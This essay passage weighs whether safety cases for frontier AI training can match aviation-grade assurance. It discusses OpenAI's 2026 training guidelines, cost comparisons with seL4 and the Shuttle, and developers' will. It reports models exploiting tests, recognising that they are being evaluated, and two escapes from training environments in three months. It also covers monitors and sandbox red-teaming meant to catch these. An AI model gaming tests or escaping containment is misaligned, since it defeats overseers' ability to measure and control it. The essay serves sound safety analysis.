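A safety case requires less than a complete proof because it can combine proofs, tests and judgement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why each system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) re-examine the idea using the experience of safety-critical industries, which have a longer history of making safety cases.

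OpenAI adopted the idea for training on 28 September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

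The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. Under them, developers should clean their training data, penalise models that exploit the tests, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. They should also have strong models attack the isolated environments used for training, to find gaps before a real escape. Monitors should be able to pause a run automatically, and developers should keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit.

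Mowshowitz thinks the full list is good but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it. He is right that good practices don't make a safety case by themselves. OpenAI would also have to state a claim, such as a limit on the chance that an agent escapes during a run, and explain why the practices are enough to support it. Aviation has a similar gap, since nobody knows exactly why satisfying the objectives of DO-178C makes failures rare. But decades of flights suggest that it does, and OpenAI has no comparable record, having had two escapes in three months.

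By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process and was training its frontier models without live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". A safety case of this kind can therefore support a claim about containment during training, but it offers much less support for a claim that the AI would behave well if it escaped.

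### Whether money is the constraint

Companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. The table compares that spending, assumed to be $300 billion, with what people have paid, or might pay, for high assurance.

| Work | Cost | Time to spend as much at $300 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, whole project | $6.1 million | 11 minutes |
| Shuttle flight software, development and 30 years of flights | $1.25 billion | 1.5 days |
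| Proving 10 million lines, if cost grows in line with size | $4 billion | 5 days |
| Proving 10 million lines, if cost grows with the square of size | $4 trillion | 13 years |

The dollar figures come from different decades, and the last two rows are extrapolated from seL4 rather than taken from budgets. But the historical programmes were so cheap by comparison that adjusting for inflation would hardly matter, and the optimists are right about the money.

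Spending on AI safety research was small in 2023, at under $150 million according to an estimate cited by Tegmark and Omohundro. Developers have since accepted larger costs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and that stricter security caused significant costs and delays. A 20% increase is noticeable, but proving seL4 correct probably raised its cost at least sixfold.

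Lack of knowledge is a more serious constraint. NASA could pay for more inspections and know roughly what it would get. Barak would like AI developers to be able to improve reliability just as predictably by spending more resources, but he writes that nobody knows how to do this today. Yudkowsky compares the problem to asking an aerospace engineer for a virus that stops ageing. The engineer's careful methods wouldn't help, because they start from a design that should work according to known science. If a developer spent ten times as much on assurance and the failure rate in unfamiliar situations fell by a predictable amount, that would be strong evidence against this part of the fourth premise.

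Time may be short as well. Barak notes that aviation's death rate per passenger kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, so it halved roughly every seven and a half years. At that pace, it would fall by only about 30% in four years. In January 2025, Barak expected AI to reach AGI within two to four years. AI developers can learn faster than aviation did from common failures, because their models handle an enormous number of requests, but they can't learn this way from situations that haven't happened yet. Frequent releases also leave little time to study each model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after its predecessor, while a Shuttle software release took about three years.

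In 2026, the evidence changed more on developers' will than on any other part of the argument. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports until he left, as saying that the company is "failing to achieve the level of care" he thinks necessary. Byrnes doubts that any AI company has the ability, culture, time or even desire to do rigorous engineering of this kind. But OpenAI paused training and gave up a finished model, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. These were real sacrifices, but the delays lasted weeks, and a company that expects its rivals to continue has a strong reason to keep delays short.

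OpenAI seems to agree that competition is a problem. On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, it argued for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom, it wants every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed level of capability. This would help remove the disadvantage careful developers face. But the proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits. Outsiders also can't check the measurements OpenAI published to help define the limits, because they come from its internal code.

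Aviation relies on enforcement rather than goodwill. Airlines corrected thousands of A320s in a weekend because EASA would not let them carry passengers until they had. If a regulator had similar power to stop a training run, and used it at least once against a developer's wishes, it would be much harder to defend the claim that nobody has the will to demand high assurance.
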